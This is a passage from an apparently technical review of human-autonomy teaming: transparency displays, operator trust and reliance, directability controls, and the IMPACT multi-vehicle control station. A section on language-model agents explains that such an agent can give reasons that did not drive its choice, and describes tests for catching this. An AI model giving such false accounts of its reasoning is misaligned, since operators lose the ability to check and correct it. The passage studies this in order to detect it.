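*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a replication by Stowers and others that separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again highest with the most information, and workload again did not increase, but this time participants took significantly longer to respond. The new interface moved most of the transparency information into text and a sliding scale below the map, and participants probably spent the extra time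 reading it.

In both experiments, each new display kept all the information from the one before. The experiments therefore show that adding predictions to reasons helped, but not whether predictions alone would have worked as well. That might matter to a designer short of screen space, since the SAT model treats its levels as independent.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a later experiment, with fuller figures for each kind of decision. For each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates had 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. They had to weigh each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and adjust for conditions such as rain along its path. A software aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

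For half the missions, the display showed only how heavily the aid weighted each of the three criteria. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, the score it had calculated, and every condition it had included in the calculation. If the aid left the rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the aid's graph, so a careful participant could catch the mistake.

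| Average result | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one for rejecting wrong advice. They amount to about four more correct choices per 100 missions, nearly all from accepting good advice.

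In 20 practice missions without the aid, the students chose correctly about 83% of the time and took about 14 seconds per decision. Their accuracy was almost the same with the aid at low transparency. The comparison is rough because they were still learning during practice, but it suggests that the aid mainly saved time until the display showed how the aid had reached its recommendation.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, helps explain why rejections hardly improved. It separates a person's ability to tell good advice from bad, called sensitivity, from their general inclination to agree, called bias. If H is the proportion of right advice accepted, F is the proportion of wrong advice accepted, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, then:

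- sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), and a higher value means better discrimination
- bias is −½(z(H) + z(F)), and a value below zero means a leaning towards agreement.

With high transparency, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and average bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, meaning participants became better at judging the advice but also more willing to follow it. Both changes led them to accept correct advice more often, but the changes had opposite effects on how often they accepted wrong advice and largely cancelled out.

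### Why operators still accept wrong advice

Other experiments have found the same leaning towards agreement. The result was worse in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, where greater transparency made participants more biased towards the aid, less likely to reject its mistakes and less able to tell good advice from bad.

The benefit of transparency seems to depend on how reliable the agent is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and others told participants before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. Higher transparency helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. Gegoff and others suspect that participants had stopped examining the display closely when reliability was high. Mercado's agent, whose transparency did help people reject wrong plans, was wrong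 in three missions out of eight, often enough to keep them checking.

Recommendations may discourage operators from checking the information they are shown. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separately varied two things that earlier experiments had combined: how much extra information the display gave and whether it recommended a vehicle. Participants were faster and more accurate with recommendations, but worse at noticing when the displayed information was inaccurate. The extra information sped up decisions and reduced workload, but improved accuracy significantly only when a recommendation came with it. Withholding the recommendation would therefore make operators more watchful, but they would make more wrong choices overall.

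In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever some participants' trust in the aid was inappropriate, they received a prompt to take their time and check the display. Higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time and workload, but the prompts did not improve accuracy, regardless of the level of transparency.

The evidence on speed and effort is more reassuring. In most experiments, transparency left decision time and workload unchanged or slightly reduced them. The main exceptions are the replication by Stowers and others and a 2014 study by Helldin and others, in which participants classified targets with the help of software. Showing them the sensors' accuracy and the uncertainty of each classification led to more correct answers and more trust, but also slower decisions and a higher workload.

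### Reasons for operators who watch or plan routes

The plan-choice experiments gave people no other task, but Selkowitz and others had their participants watch a simulated street scene for threats while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried the squad's supplies. Icons showed what the robot was doing, then also the main reason for it (saving time, for instance), then its predictions, and finally its uncertainty.

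Participants understood the robot's reasons better when the display included its predictions than when it showed only its actions and motive. Adding uncertainty information brought no further benefit, and workload was the same with all four displays. The robot's expected gains and losses may have explained its choice better than a motive icon could. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (2015), an earlier experiment in which people also supervised a robot in a simulated city, found that transparency helped them calibrate their trust but did not improve their situation awareness.

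Wright and others tested how much an agent should explain its suggestions. Their participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", and a third saw the reason with a time, such as "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Seeing the reason made participants less complacent and improved their route choices without adding to their workload. Adding the time removed the benefit and left participants about as complacent as those who saw no reason.

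The time was meant to show when RoboLeader had received the report, but "1 hour" could equally mean that the convoy would reach the fog in an hour. To follow the earlier advice to show the age of information, a designer could use a label such as "reported 1 hour ago", which takes up little more space and has only one meaning.

In a second experiment, Wright and others gave participants information about both the original and the proposed route. The agent's reasons no longer helped much, and they seemed to harm the performance of participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Participants who could already compare the routes needed an explanation less, much as the operators in the L-PRISM experiments had little need for state diagrams.

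### Whether the benefits carry over to other systems

Reviews of this research reach different conclusions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) examined 17 experiments relevant to safety-critical work. Transparency tended to help overall, most clearly where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, but results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built information about the agent into the main display.

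Rajabiyazdi (2023) was more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. She found 46 experiments that met her criteria and combined results statistically where the designs were similar enough. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she reports that she could not conclude from one set of ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average. She considers the evidence for transparency as a generalisable design principle to be weak.

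The two reviews conflict less than they appear to. Van de Merwe and colleagues described the direction of results across studies, while Rajabiyazdi asked whether the average benefit was clear enough to expect in comparable studies. Ten studies with different tasks can mostly find effects in the same direction and still leave the average uncertain. Her analysis does not show that transparency is useless. She had not yet checked for publication bias, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit in published results.

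Nearly all the participants described so far were students or other novices, but researchers have also tested experts. The three simulator studies in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* used licensed nuclear plant crews. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, such studies have generally found that transparency improves performance, but Rajabiyazdi lists a 2019 study by Skraaning and Jamieson among the conflicting results.

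These reviews justify trying a display of the agent's reasons, particularly when the operator has to accept or reject its proposals, but the display still needs to be tested with real operators doing the real task. The test should include a separate count of the wrong proposals that operators accept, because overall accuracy can rise even when operators miss as many mistakes as before.

### Why "Complete" does not fit neural networks

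For Complete transparency, Hooper and colleagues require that the agent make its computations available and that the user be able to understand its behaviour from them. The route planner meets both requirements if it shows its computations, because anyone can add up the lengths of two routes and see which is shorter. With a neural network, the user may have access to the computations and still be unable to understand the behaviour from them.

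A small network that recommends a drone might take 20 input numbers and pass them through two layers of 100 units each to produce a single score. It would have 2,000 connections into the first layer, 10,000 between the layers and 100 into the output, so each recommendation would take 12,100 multiplications. A developer can record every one, but an operator who checked one per second would need more than three hours and would only confirm the arithmetic, without learning why the network recommended Drone 3. Many networks in current use are millions of times larger.

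A developer could rate this network Complete because its computations are available, while an HMI designer could rate it None because they give an operator no straightforward indication of how or why it produced its output. Both ratings fit the definitions. Instead of assigning one level, the team can avoid this problem by recording separately whether engineers can inspect the full computation and what a trained operator can explain about a decision in the time available. The team can test the latter by showing operators a recommendation, changing one input, and asking them whether the recommendation will change.

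An explanation that takes longer than the time available is little better than none. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a fictional aid that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If controllers repeatedly fail to make sense of its recommendations, they may start to ignore all of them, including good ones, or they may follow even bad ones without understanding them.

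Developers often give operators a simplified explanation of a learned model's output. Rajabiyazdi tested two common forms, using a model that assessed the condition of parts of a hydraulic system, such as its pump and valve, from sensor data. For each part, 24 chemical engineering students decided whether to leave it, expect to replace it or replace it immediately. One display showed how much each sensor reading had influenced the model's assessment, another showed the rules that led to the assessment, and a third showed both.

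She found no evidence that the explanations improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the model, though with 24 participants the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The model consisted of decision trees, which are sets of branching yes-or-no questions, and the team had adjusted the number and depth of the trees to make them easier to follow. It should have been much easier to explain than a neural network.

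Operators' opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. Rajabiyazdi cites a 2019 study by Adhikari and others in which people who saw more of a learned model's reasoning said they understood it better, but performed worse.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

An agent built on a language model can give its reasons in plain sentences and answer follow-up questions. It produces these answers the same way it produces all its text, by repeatedly generating a likely next piece from the text so far. An explanation such as "I chose Drone 3 because it is the nearest" is therefore not guaranteed to describe what led to the choice.

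The aid in the 2024 experiment with 131 students displayed a graph of the actual numbers behind its recommendation, so when its calculation left out the rain, the rain was also missing from the graph. A language model could leave out the rain and still generate an explanation that lists the weather as a factor. Even with an accurate graph, the students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations. Operators would be even less likely to catch a mistake if the explanation hid it.

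Some models write out their working before they answer. This working is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, because the model generates its answer partly from it. But the working may still omit other influences on the answer. Researchers look for such omissions by planting a hint in a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the working mentions it.

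A development team can run a similar test on its own agent. If the agent says it chose Drone 3 because it was nearest, the team can move Drone 5 closer than Drone 3 and ask again. If the agent still recommends Drone 3 and still calls it the nearest, it has given a false reason. The team should repeat each version many times because, as Larwood and colleagues point out, generative models vary their outputs by design and may respond differently to the same input. The test covers only the changes the team thinks of, and even ten conditions that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations.

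Fluent wording may also affect how far people follow the advice. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with agents, distinguishes trust, a belief about the agent, from reliance, how far the agent influences what people do. It cites one study in which assertive phrasing made people rely on an AI more without trusting it more, and another that found no direct effect of assertiveness on reliance. The evidence is divided, but a team that measures only trust could miss a change in behaviour. Designers can at least control the agent's tone by having it fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text.

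### What the interface can show instead

When nobody can confirm an agent's stated reasons, the display can give the operator facts that other software has recorded or calculated.

The operator can learn which evidence the agent retrieved. The software around a language model can log each map, weather report and set of position data, with the time the agent retrieved it, and the display can list them beside the recommendation. The log doesn't prove that the agent gave the weather report any weight, but if the agent never opened the report, the operator knows that it had no part in the decision. The list also helps with mistakes like the one in Mercado's experiment, where outside information made the plan wrong. An operator who sees no intelligence report on the list knows to consider it separately.

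Showing the operator the alternatives the agent rejected is also useful, if something other than the agent's own explanation supports the comparison. For example, a route calculator can compute arrival time and fuel use for both drones and show them side by side. The operator can then see that Drone 3 saves four minutes and decide whether that is worth the risk of being seen from the coast, whatever reason the agent gave.

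Confidence is harder to present well. In the 2024 experiment, half the participants were told whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, after learning that these meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. The labels made no difference to overall accuracy, although participants did use them. When the aid was only somewhat confident, they rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, and high transparency did not help them tell the two apart.

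Results were more promising in a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter of an aid that warned pilots about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw how confident the aid was in each case were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But the aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting all low-confidence advice. If an aid were right 60% of the time at low confidence, rejecting that advice would be wrong more often than right. A low-confidence label on such an aid is useful only if the operator has an independent way to check the advice, and the display should make that check easy to start.

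The confidence label also has to be accurate. Larwood and colleagues note that AI systems routinely lack methods for estimating their own uncertainty, and a language model asked how sure it is will just generate more text. A team can check the labels by grouping past recommendations by stated confidence and counting how many in each group were right. If the agent was highly confident 50 times and right 45 times, the display can show "right in 45 of 50 similar cases", which is more informative than "highly confident". With only 50 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The cases must also resemble the current one, because a record from calm weather is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in a storm.

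The same records can show whether operators are still checking recommendations. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring the records for unusual patterns of acceptance. An operator who has accepted 200 recommendations in a row from an aid that is right three times out of four has probably accepted about 50 wrong ones.

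## Directability: what the operator can change, and how

An operator who learns that an aircraft turned because of an overcautious separation limit still needs a way to change that limit. Directability measures how far the agent allows such changes. Hooper and colleagues emphasise "the imposition of will", meaning that the agent has to do what the operator wanted. A control that changes the agent's behaviour, but not in the way the operator wanted, gets a low rating.

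This definition came from comparing several older ones. In some, a supervisor sets policies that the agent follows while it runs, and in another, users change a planner's default assumptions. In each case, an outside party, which can be another agent, influences what the agent does.

### Five levels and six kinds of control

The levels of directability are:

- None: the operator cannot get a particular result by changing the agent's inputs.
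- Minimal: the operator can change some of the agent's outputs, decisions or actions, but the result may not be the one they wanted.
- Limited: the operator can change some of the inputs to get the results they want from some of the outputs.
- Moderate: the operator can get the results they want, but only indirectly.
- Complete: the operator can get the results they want directly.

"Inputs" here include the variables and techniques the agent uses in its computation, so an internal software setting counts as an input if the operator can access it.

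Moderate and Complete directability can differ in how much effort they require from the operator. Suppose an operator wants a drone to approach a building from the north. With Complete directability, they draw the approach on the map. With Moderate directability, they might have to mark a temporary no-fly zone to the south to leave the planner no other route. This works, but the operator has to predict how the planner will choose a route, and the zone may divert other drones too.

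Hooper and colleagues define the levels by results and do not match them to particular controls. For a drone that plans its own route, six common controls might correspond as follows:

| Control | Example | Directability it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop or abort | Break off and return to base | Complete over whether the task continues, None over how the drone does it |
| Choose a goal | Click on the building to inspect | Complete over the destination, None over the route |
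| Add a constraint | Mark a valley as off limits | Limited, because it rules out some routes without selecting one |
| Adjust a parameter | Give fuel more weight than time | Minimal if the operator cannot foresee the effect, Moderate if they can reach the result they want by adjusting it |
| Edit a plan | Drag part of the route across a river | Complete over the parts that the operator can edit |
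| Take over by hand | Fly the drone with a joystick | Complete over the drone's movement, but it bypasses the agent |

Most of these controls rate differently depending on the function. The original route planner's operator can click on any destination, but Hooper and colleagues rate the planner's directability as None because it never deviates from the shortest route. That rating applies to the choice of route. By their definitions, the choice of destination would be Complete, but they gave separate ratings by function only after the rework. Developers and designers can prevent confusion by always naming the function, as in "Complete for destination, None for route".

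Manual control fits the definition of directability poorly, because directability concerns changes to the agent's operation, and an operator using a joystick replaces the agent. A team that counted manual control could rate any vehicle with a joystick as Complete, even if the operator had no influence over the agent while it was driving. It is better to record manual control separately.

Adjusting a parameter often gives the operator less control than it appears to. Suppose a planner calculates each route's cost as its time in minutes plus w times its fuel in litres, then picks the cheapest. The operator sets w with a slider. There are three routes:

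- Route A takes 20 minutes and 6 litres, so it costs 20 + 6w.
- Route B takes 26 minutes and 4 litres, so it costs 26 + 4w.
- Route C takes 24 minutes and 5.2 litres, so it costs 24 + 5.2w.

The planner picks A when w is below 3 and B when it is above 3. Moving the slider from 0 to 2.9 doesn't change the route, but moving it just past 3 switches the route from A to B. No setting produces C, which ranks above A only if w is above 5 and above B only if w is below about 1.7. An operator who wants C, perhaps because it stays out of sight of the coast, needs to be able to edit the plan or rule out the other two routes. The slider is still useful when the mission's priorities change, since a planner with fixed weights would keep optimising for the old ones.

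### The sense-and-avoid agent

The Air Force Research Laboratory's sense-and-avoid agent shows what can happen when developers do not plan for such controls. Hooper and colleagues rate its directability only Minimal, because the operator has little control over how it responds to its inputs. They rate its agility High, because it reacts readily to new sensor information.

The laboratory later decided that operators should be able to adapt the agent when the operational environment changed. It wanted them to control:

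- the priorities of the avoidance rules, which determine which rule prevails when two of them conflict
- the values in those rules, such as the well-clear distance, which is how far the vehicle must stay from other aircraft to count as safely clear of them
- the minimum separation threshold for manoeuvres, which affects how close another aircraft can come before the agent steers away
- which rules the agent may break, such as right of way.

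For example, an operator might want a longer distance near a busy airport but a shorter one over a disaster area, where rescue helicopters keep passing and a drone set to a longer distance would keep leaving its position.

The developers had assumed that the agent would never need an HMI, and that any HMI it did get would not have to connect to the agent's processing. Much of the agent's core functionality rested on these assumptions, which made the controls hard to add later. The second assumption probably caused more of the difficulty, because a display can often use what an agent already outputs, such as this one's trajectories, but a control has to connect to the calculation that produces them.

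Hooper and colleagues do not describe the code, but such a problem could arise if a developer connected a new control to only some of the calculations that use a value. An agent might use the same fixed distance to decide whether there is a conflict, how sharply to turn and when to resume its course. If the control changed only the first two calculations, the aircraft could turn away, resume its course too early and have to turn away again. Rule priorities can be even harder to change. If the program always checks right of way before separation, that order is part of its structure, and there is no single number to change.

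Adjustable settings also create more work for testers. Four rules can be ranked in 24 orders, and there are 16 combinations of rules that the agent could be allowed to break. With a choice of five distances, that makes 24 × 16 × 5 = 1,920 configurations, compared with one for the fixed agent. Some would be equivalent, but a team would still need to test many of them against a wide range of traffic.

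Hooper and colleagues think early planning would have avoided the problem. That is plausible for a distance, which a developer can store as a named setting from the start. It is less clear for permission to break a rule, because the agent then needs another way to decide what to do, and that takes extra work at any stage. Hooper and colleagues have no comparable project that used the descriptors from the beginning, so their estimate of the savings is a judgement in hindsight. They suggest a more modest use for the ratings once an agent is finished. HMI designers can use them to see what the agent cannot support before anyone promises operators a control that will not work.

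### Which controls need limits or a second approval

An operator who can adjust a setting should not necessarily be free to choose any value. Hooper and colleagues do not propose limits for the sense-and-avoid controls, but the possible harm from each suggests some:

| Control | What a bad setting could do | Reasonable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Well-clear distance | Leave too little time to correct a mistake, or cause constant detours | A range approved before the flight |
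| Separation threshold | Make the agent manoeuvre too late or when it has no need to | An approved range, with a check that it is consistent with the well-clear distance |
| Rule priorities | Produce manoeuvres that nobody has tested | A choice between a few tested orders |
| Rules the agent may break | Surprise pilots who expect the drone to give way | A second person's approval, which expires after a set time |

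A larger well-clear distance is usually safer, so the lower limit matters most. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined speed of 120 metres per second cover 1,200 metres in ten seconds and 600 metres in five, so halving the distance halves the time left to react if something goes wrong when they reach it. The upper limit matters too, because in crowded airspace a drone that tries to stay very far from one aircraft may turn towards another.

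A second person's approval is most useful when a setting puts at risk people who have no say in it, such as the crew of another aircraft. But two people cannot discuss a conflict that will be over in ten seconds, so they should agree before the flight which rules the agent may break, where and for how long. The operator can then act alone within those terms. The second person also needs to see the expected traffic and the reason for the request, or the approval becomes a formality.

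An operator should not need anyone's approval to stop a system, and for some weapon systems the law can require a way to deactivate them. Designers still have to decide what the system does when told to stop. A truck can usually halt where it is, but an aircraft that abandons an avoidance turn halfway may be in more danger than one that completes it. A better abort command would let the aircraft finish the turn and then circle at an agreed height.

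Some limits apply to a whole plan, so no range on a single setting can enforce them. Hughes and colleagues describe a tool for this called the Specification Pattern Editor and Checker (SPEC). The operator writes a requirement in English, and the tool converts it into temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually be true. For example, "whenever fuel is low, the drone eventually returns to base" becomes

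G(fuel low → F at base),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Other software, called a model checker, represents the system as a finite set of states and automatically tests it against the requirement. The aim was to check drones' assignments and routes against the mission's objectives, constraints and rules of engagement, both before and during the mission.

The tool's designers focused on escorting a ground convoy. To learn what operators would need, they asked people experienced in evaluating multi-drone surveillance to think aloud through a difficult scenario, in which events rerouted the convoy and there were sometimes too few drones for all the tasks. This is a sensible way to discover which limits matter, but someone still has to write the right rule. In the fuel example, "eventually" sets no deadline, so a plan could satisfy the formula even if the drone returned far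 too late, unless the model also represents how fast the drone burns fuel.

### Calling plays at the IMPACT control station

An operator may have time to adjust one aircraft's settings individually, but needs a quicker way to direct a dozen vehicles. One solution is the play, which, as in sport, is a named, pre-defined team task. The operator calls a play and then adjusts it. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) applied the idea to one or a few people supervising teams of unmanned vehicles, possibly while doing something else, such as flying their own aircraft.

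IMPACT, the Air Force prototype that lets one operator direct a mixed group of vehicles, is built around plays. Its operator defends a simulated military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. Rowe, Spriggs and Hooper (2015), in *Fusion*, describe the software framework that connects the station's components. If the operator wants to watch a building from the air, the process is as follows:

1. The operator calls an air surveillance play and selects the building. Fusion sends this goal to an allocation agent.
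2. The allocation agent recommends a vehicle, taking into account travel time, fuel use and environmental conditions.
3. A separate planner works out the quickest route that respects constraints such as no-fly zones.
4. Fusion displays the result as a candidate plan for the operator to review and accept.
5. Once the operator has accepted the plan, the simulated vehicle carries it out. A monitoring component alerts the operator to problems, such as a vehicle that will not arrive on time.

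The operator chooses the play and its location, and can leave the rest to the software or specify more. For example, the operator might choose the sensor because visibility is poor, which is information the software may lack. Later versions also let operators steer vehicles manually. A single play can therefore include most of the controls in the earlier table, from choosing a goal to editing the plan, and the operator uses only those the situation requires.

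The components exchange messages in different formats through a central hub, but the operator sees a single system that seems to do all the planning. This makes the station simpler to use, but an operator who dislikes a plan needs to influence the component responsible, which is the allocation agent if the vehicle is wrong and the planner if the route is wrong. With only a "reject" button, they might receive the same recommendation again. Designers should therefore rate the directability of each component separately, including the monitor, since an operator may want to be warned when a vehicle is two minutes late on one task but only when it is ten minutes late on another.

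The number of plans shown also affects the operator's control. In a related experiment, the plans differed in mission points, time, fuel and chance of detection. A display with only the highest-scoring plan was significantly less effective than displays with four or eight plans. Showing four plans lets the operator choose a different balance between speed and risk without adjusting any weights, instead of only accepting or rejecting the planner's choice.

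### Trying a change in the sandbox

IMPACT gives the operator a separate display, called the sandbox, for trying out changes. Changes made there don't reach the vehicles until the operator commits to them. The operator can examine a proposed plan, alter some of its parameters and see the new result, while another screen continues to show what every vehicle is doing.

The idea came from a rewind function. Rowe and colleagues designed Fusion to record the state of its components about 30 times a second, so that an operator could pause the scenario and review earlier events. The operator needs a place to do this without losing sight of the present, and can use the same place to try out future actions.

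In IMPACT, the sandbox became the operator's main workspace for calling plays and reading chat messages. The other three screens showed the live map, sensor images and supporting tools or reference information. On the maps, solid lines marked the routes of vehicles on patrol or carrying out a play, and dashed lines marked plays the operator was still preparing. Each play had its own colour.

A sandbox improves directability most when the operator cannot predict what a control will do. With the fuel slider described earlier, a preview would immediately show that a small movement had switched the route from A to B. Route C would still be unavailable, but the operator would learn that before committing.

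Previews also go out of date. A drone flying at 25 metres per second travels a kilometre in the 40 seconds its operator spends comparing options, and by then a different drone may be closer to the target. The sandbox should recalculate the plan when the operator commits and highlight any important change, or at least show how old the preview is.

Another risk is that operators forget to confirm an instruction. In one IMPACT experiment, two operators called plays by voice but left them unconfirmed while they worked on others. These calls took an average of about 14 minutes to complete. There were only three of them, but the problem could occur with any interface that separates preparing an instruction from sending it. A clear reminder beside the vehicle on the live map might prevent it.

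### What IMPACT's evaluations found

The first IMPACT experiment was mainly a trial of the interface. Seven Air Force volunteers took part, and six finished. Three of the seven had flown unmanned aircraft, and four had worked in base security. After about an hour of training, each used 13 types of play to direct six vehicles in a 20-minute scenario that began with a suspicious boat. They could call plays by mouse, touch or voice.

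Rowe and colleagues report positive feedback from every participant, but touch and speech input caused problems. No participant completed a play correctly by touch, partly because the icons were small and the screen did not always register a finger. The speech system misrecognised about 22% of words, even in commands it was designed to understand. Most participants relied on the mouse.

The second experiment was a stronger test. Eight people with military experience each completed four missions of an hour each, with 12 simulated vehicles, four each in the air, on the ground and at sea. They used IMPACT, which now offered 25 types of play, for two missions and a comparison station without plays for the other two. Participants had to respond to threats, carry out scheduled inspections and answer questions from a commander, such as how long it would take to get vehicles to a gate for a show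 of force.

Participants performed better with IMPACT on several measures of mission performance and rated it as more usable. They also needed significantly fewer mouse clicks to carry out plays, but this is less informative than the performance results, because replacing a series of separate instructions with one command is almost bound to reduce clicks. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* concludes from the evaluation that the approach supports effective management of a dozen simulated vehicles.

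That conclusion is based on only eight participants, though each of them used both stations, which makes the comparison more sensitive. IMPACT also differed from the other station in several ways, including its displays of plans and their progress, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from plays. The operator managed the movements and tasks of the 12 vehicles, but a member of the research team, acting as sensor operator, interpreted the camera images. A base that adopted the design would need a second person or software to interpret the images.

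Participants called 388 plays during their 16 hours with IMPACT, or about one every two and a half minutes. They made three of these calls by voice and none by touch. All three input methods gave them the same control over the agent, so the methods would get the same directability rating, but they differed in how reliably the interface passed on instructions. If operators ignore a control, the team should check whether the interface passes on their instructions reliably before rebuilding the agent.

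Seven of the eight participants used a menu that appeared when they right-clicked on a vehicle or location. It offered only relevant plays, so it did not suggest a ground patrol for a boat. Most participants preferred speech for asking questions, despite the recognition errors. Designers can reasonably accept more errors in questions than in commands, because a misheard question wastes a few seconds, while a misheard command could send a vehicle to the wrong place.

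A later study of team structure examined whether the operator should direct everything. Each of its 24 participants worked through four 30-minute base-defence missions, two with a human teammate and two with an autonomous one. The participant supervised the teammate in the operator-driven structure, while in the role-driven structure the two had their own roles and worked more like colleagues. Every participant tried both structures, in simpler and more complex missions.

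The role-driven teams performed better on every measure and reported lower workload. Human pairs communicated more, and participants rated human teammates as more trustworthy and reliable, but team performance did not differ between human and autonomous teammates. With only 12 participants in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The result for team structure is firmer because each participant served as their own comparison. It suggests that an operator may do better to leave some decisions to a capable teammate, even when the teammate would obey. That is compatible with high directability, as long as the operator can still step in when necessary.

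An operator has to know who is doing what before stepping in. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface for Unmanned Vehicle* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022), 24 participants rated the Task Manager, a display that lists the team's tasks and lets the operator reassign parts of them. It scored 4.46 out of 5 for how it prioritised tasks and 4.42 for making the next steps clear. Participants still wanted to see progress without opening a separate window, to tell which plays belonged to which task, and to see quickly how the work was divided.

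Frost and colleagues redesigned the display in response. A bar under each task now fills in as the team completes parts of that task, and each task shares a colour with its plays. Separate columns show the operator's tasks, shared tasks and, on request, teammates' tasks. They had not yet tested whether the new version improves performance.

### Whether the descriptors shaped IMPACT

None of the publications discussed here shows that the taxonomy of four descriptors influenced the IMPACT control station, though the two are connected. Daylond Hooper co-wrote both the taxonomy and the 2015 account of Fusion, and Gloria Calhoun worked on the taxonomy and on IMPACT. The taxonomy's route planner also comes from a research initiative that fits the description of IMPACT, since it involved three military services and was led by the same laboratory.

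Hooper and colleagues never mention IMPACT by name, and they describe using the descriptors in their own projects as future work. The dates also make it less likely that the taxonomy influenced IMPACT's early design. IMPACT ran from the 2014 to the 2016 financial year, and its team spent the first year designing and building the play interface. The taxonomy appeared at a symposium in autumn 2015. The designers could have discussed the ideas before then or used them for later versions, but either claim would need separate evidence.

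The account of Fusion does not mention the taxonomy and seems to use one of its terms in a different sense. Rowe and colleagues call communication between the components "transparent" to the operator because the operator does not notice that the components are separate. This is the usual meaning in software engineering and nearly the opposite of the taxonomy's. The two papers share an author and were published in the same year, which shows how easily the confusion that the taxonomy was meant to prevent can persist.

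Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces*, reassessed the station's design with a different framework, a set of questions compiled by experts in transport planning. They found that the questions covered relevant requirements and would probably have led to some of the same design choices. Their reference list does not include the taxonomy. They recommend more research on directability for complex missions, but researchers had used that word for more than a decade before 2015, so it is weak evidence that the paper drew on the taxonomy.

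IMPACT is therefore a good example of directability in practice, but its results are not evidence that the taxonomy improves design. Showing that would require a documented project in which a rating led developers to change an agent, or a comparison of teams that used the descriptors with teams that did not.

### Directing larger groups

In the second IMPACT experiment, an operator called about 24 plays an hour for 12 vehicles, or two per vehicle. At the same rate, an operator with 50 vehicles would have to call roughly 100 plays an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which would leave little time to review the plans. Larger groups therefore need instructions that cover more vehicles or last longer.

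One recent tool aims to convert a planner's digital sketch of a mission directly into instructions that a team of robots can carry out. Another lets a single air mission commander direct crewed and uncrewed aircraft together, using software that assigns aircraft to tasks and plans their routes. A review of research on human control of drone swarms, whose members coordinate among themselves, found very little guidance for designers.

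Broader instructions make it harder to correct one vehicle. If an operator orders 20 drones to search a valley and one is heading for a power line, the operator needs to redirect that drone without cancelling the search. The interface also has to show how the correction will affect the rest of the group, because the other 19 might redistribute the search area or leave a gap that nobody notices. Designers should therefore specify directability for the group and for its individual members, just as they would for separate functions. The FleetScape pilot, who had a fleet of up to 15, relied on this kind of individual control to take over from the autopilot only when it could not solve a problem.

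Software can also change how work is divided during a mission. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues introduce STAR-SKY, a simulation for studying how to shift tasks or levels of autonomy between people and machines, depending on factors such as workload, fatigue and trust. They present only initial data from a pilot study, so it is too early to say which ways of dividing the work are best.

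A system that hands vehicles to an agent when it detects that an operator is overloaded would need to let the operator refuse the transfer or take a vehicle back, since the operator may have been about to redirect one of them. The system should not immediately reverse the operator's decision just because its estimate of their workload is still high.

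## Agility: how quickly the agent adapts, with a route planner worked through

Agility is how well an agent responds to new inputs within the time the task allows. A road may flood, a sensor may fail or a position report may turn out to be wrong. Many of the changes an agent has to handle come from events like these rather than from new operator instructions, and they often happen while the operator is busy with another vehicle.

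### Agility and its near-synonyms

Hooper and colleagues treat robustness, flexibility, resilience and adaptability as qualities that contribute to agility. An agile agent has at least one of them, but an agent can have all four and still lack agility if it cannot use them quickly enough. For an autonomous supply truck, the terms might mean the following:

- Robustness: the truck keeps to its schedule in heavy rain without changing its plan.
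- Flexibility: its operators can easily switch it from carrying fuel to carrying water.
- Resilience: it loses its satellite position, recovers and completes the delivery.
- Adaptability: it lowers its own speed as the road becomes slippery.
- Agility: it makes such a change soon enough to matter, for example by finding a way round a closed bridge before it passes the last turning.

Other professions define agility differently. Haberfellner and de Weck (2005), in *Agile SYSTEMS ENGINEERING versus AGILE SYSTEMS engineering*, call a system flexible if it is easy to change and agile if it is quick to change. In both cases they usually expect someone outside the system to make the change. By that definition, the original route planner could count as agile because its developers could replace the algorithm in an afternoon. Hooper and colleagues rate its agility None because the planner itself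 cannot respond to a blocked road.

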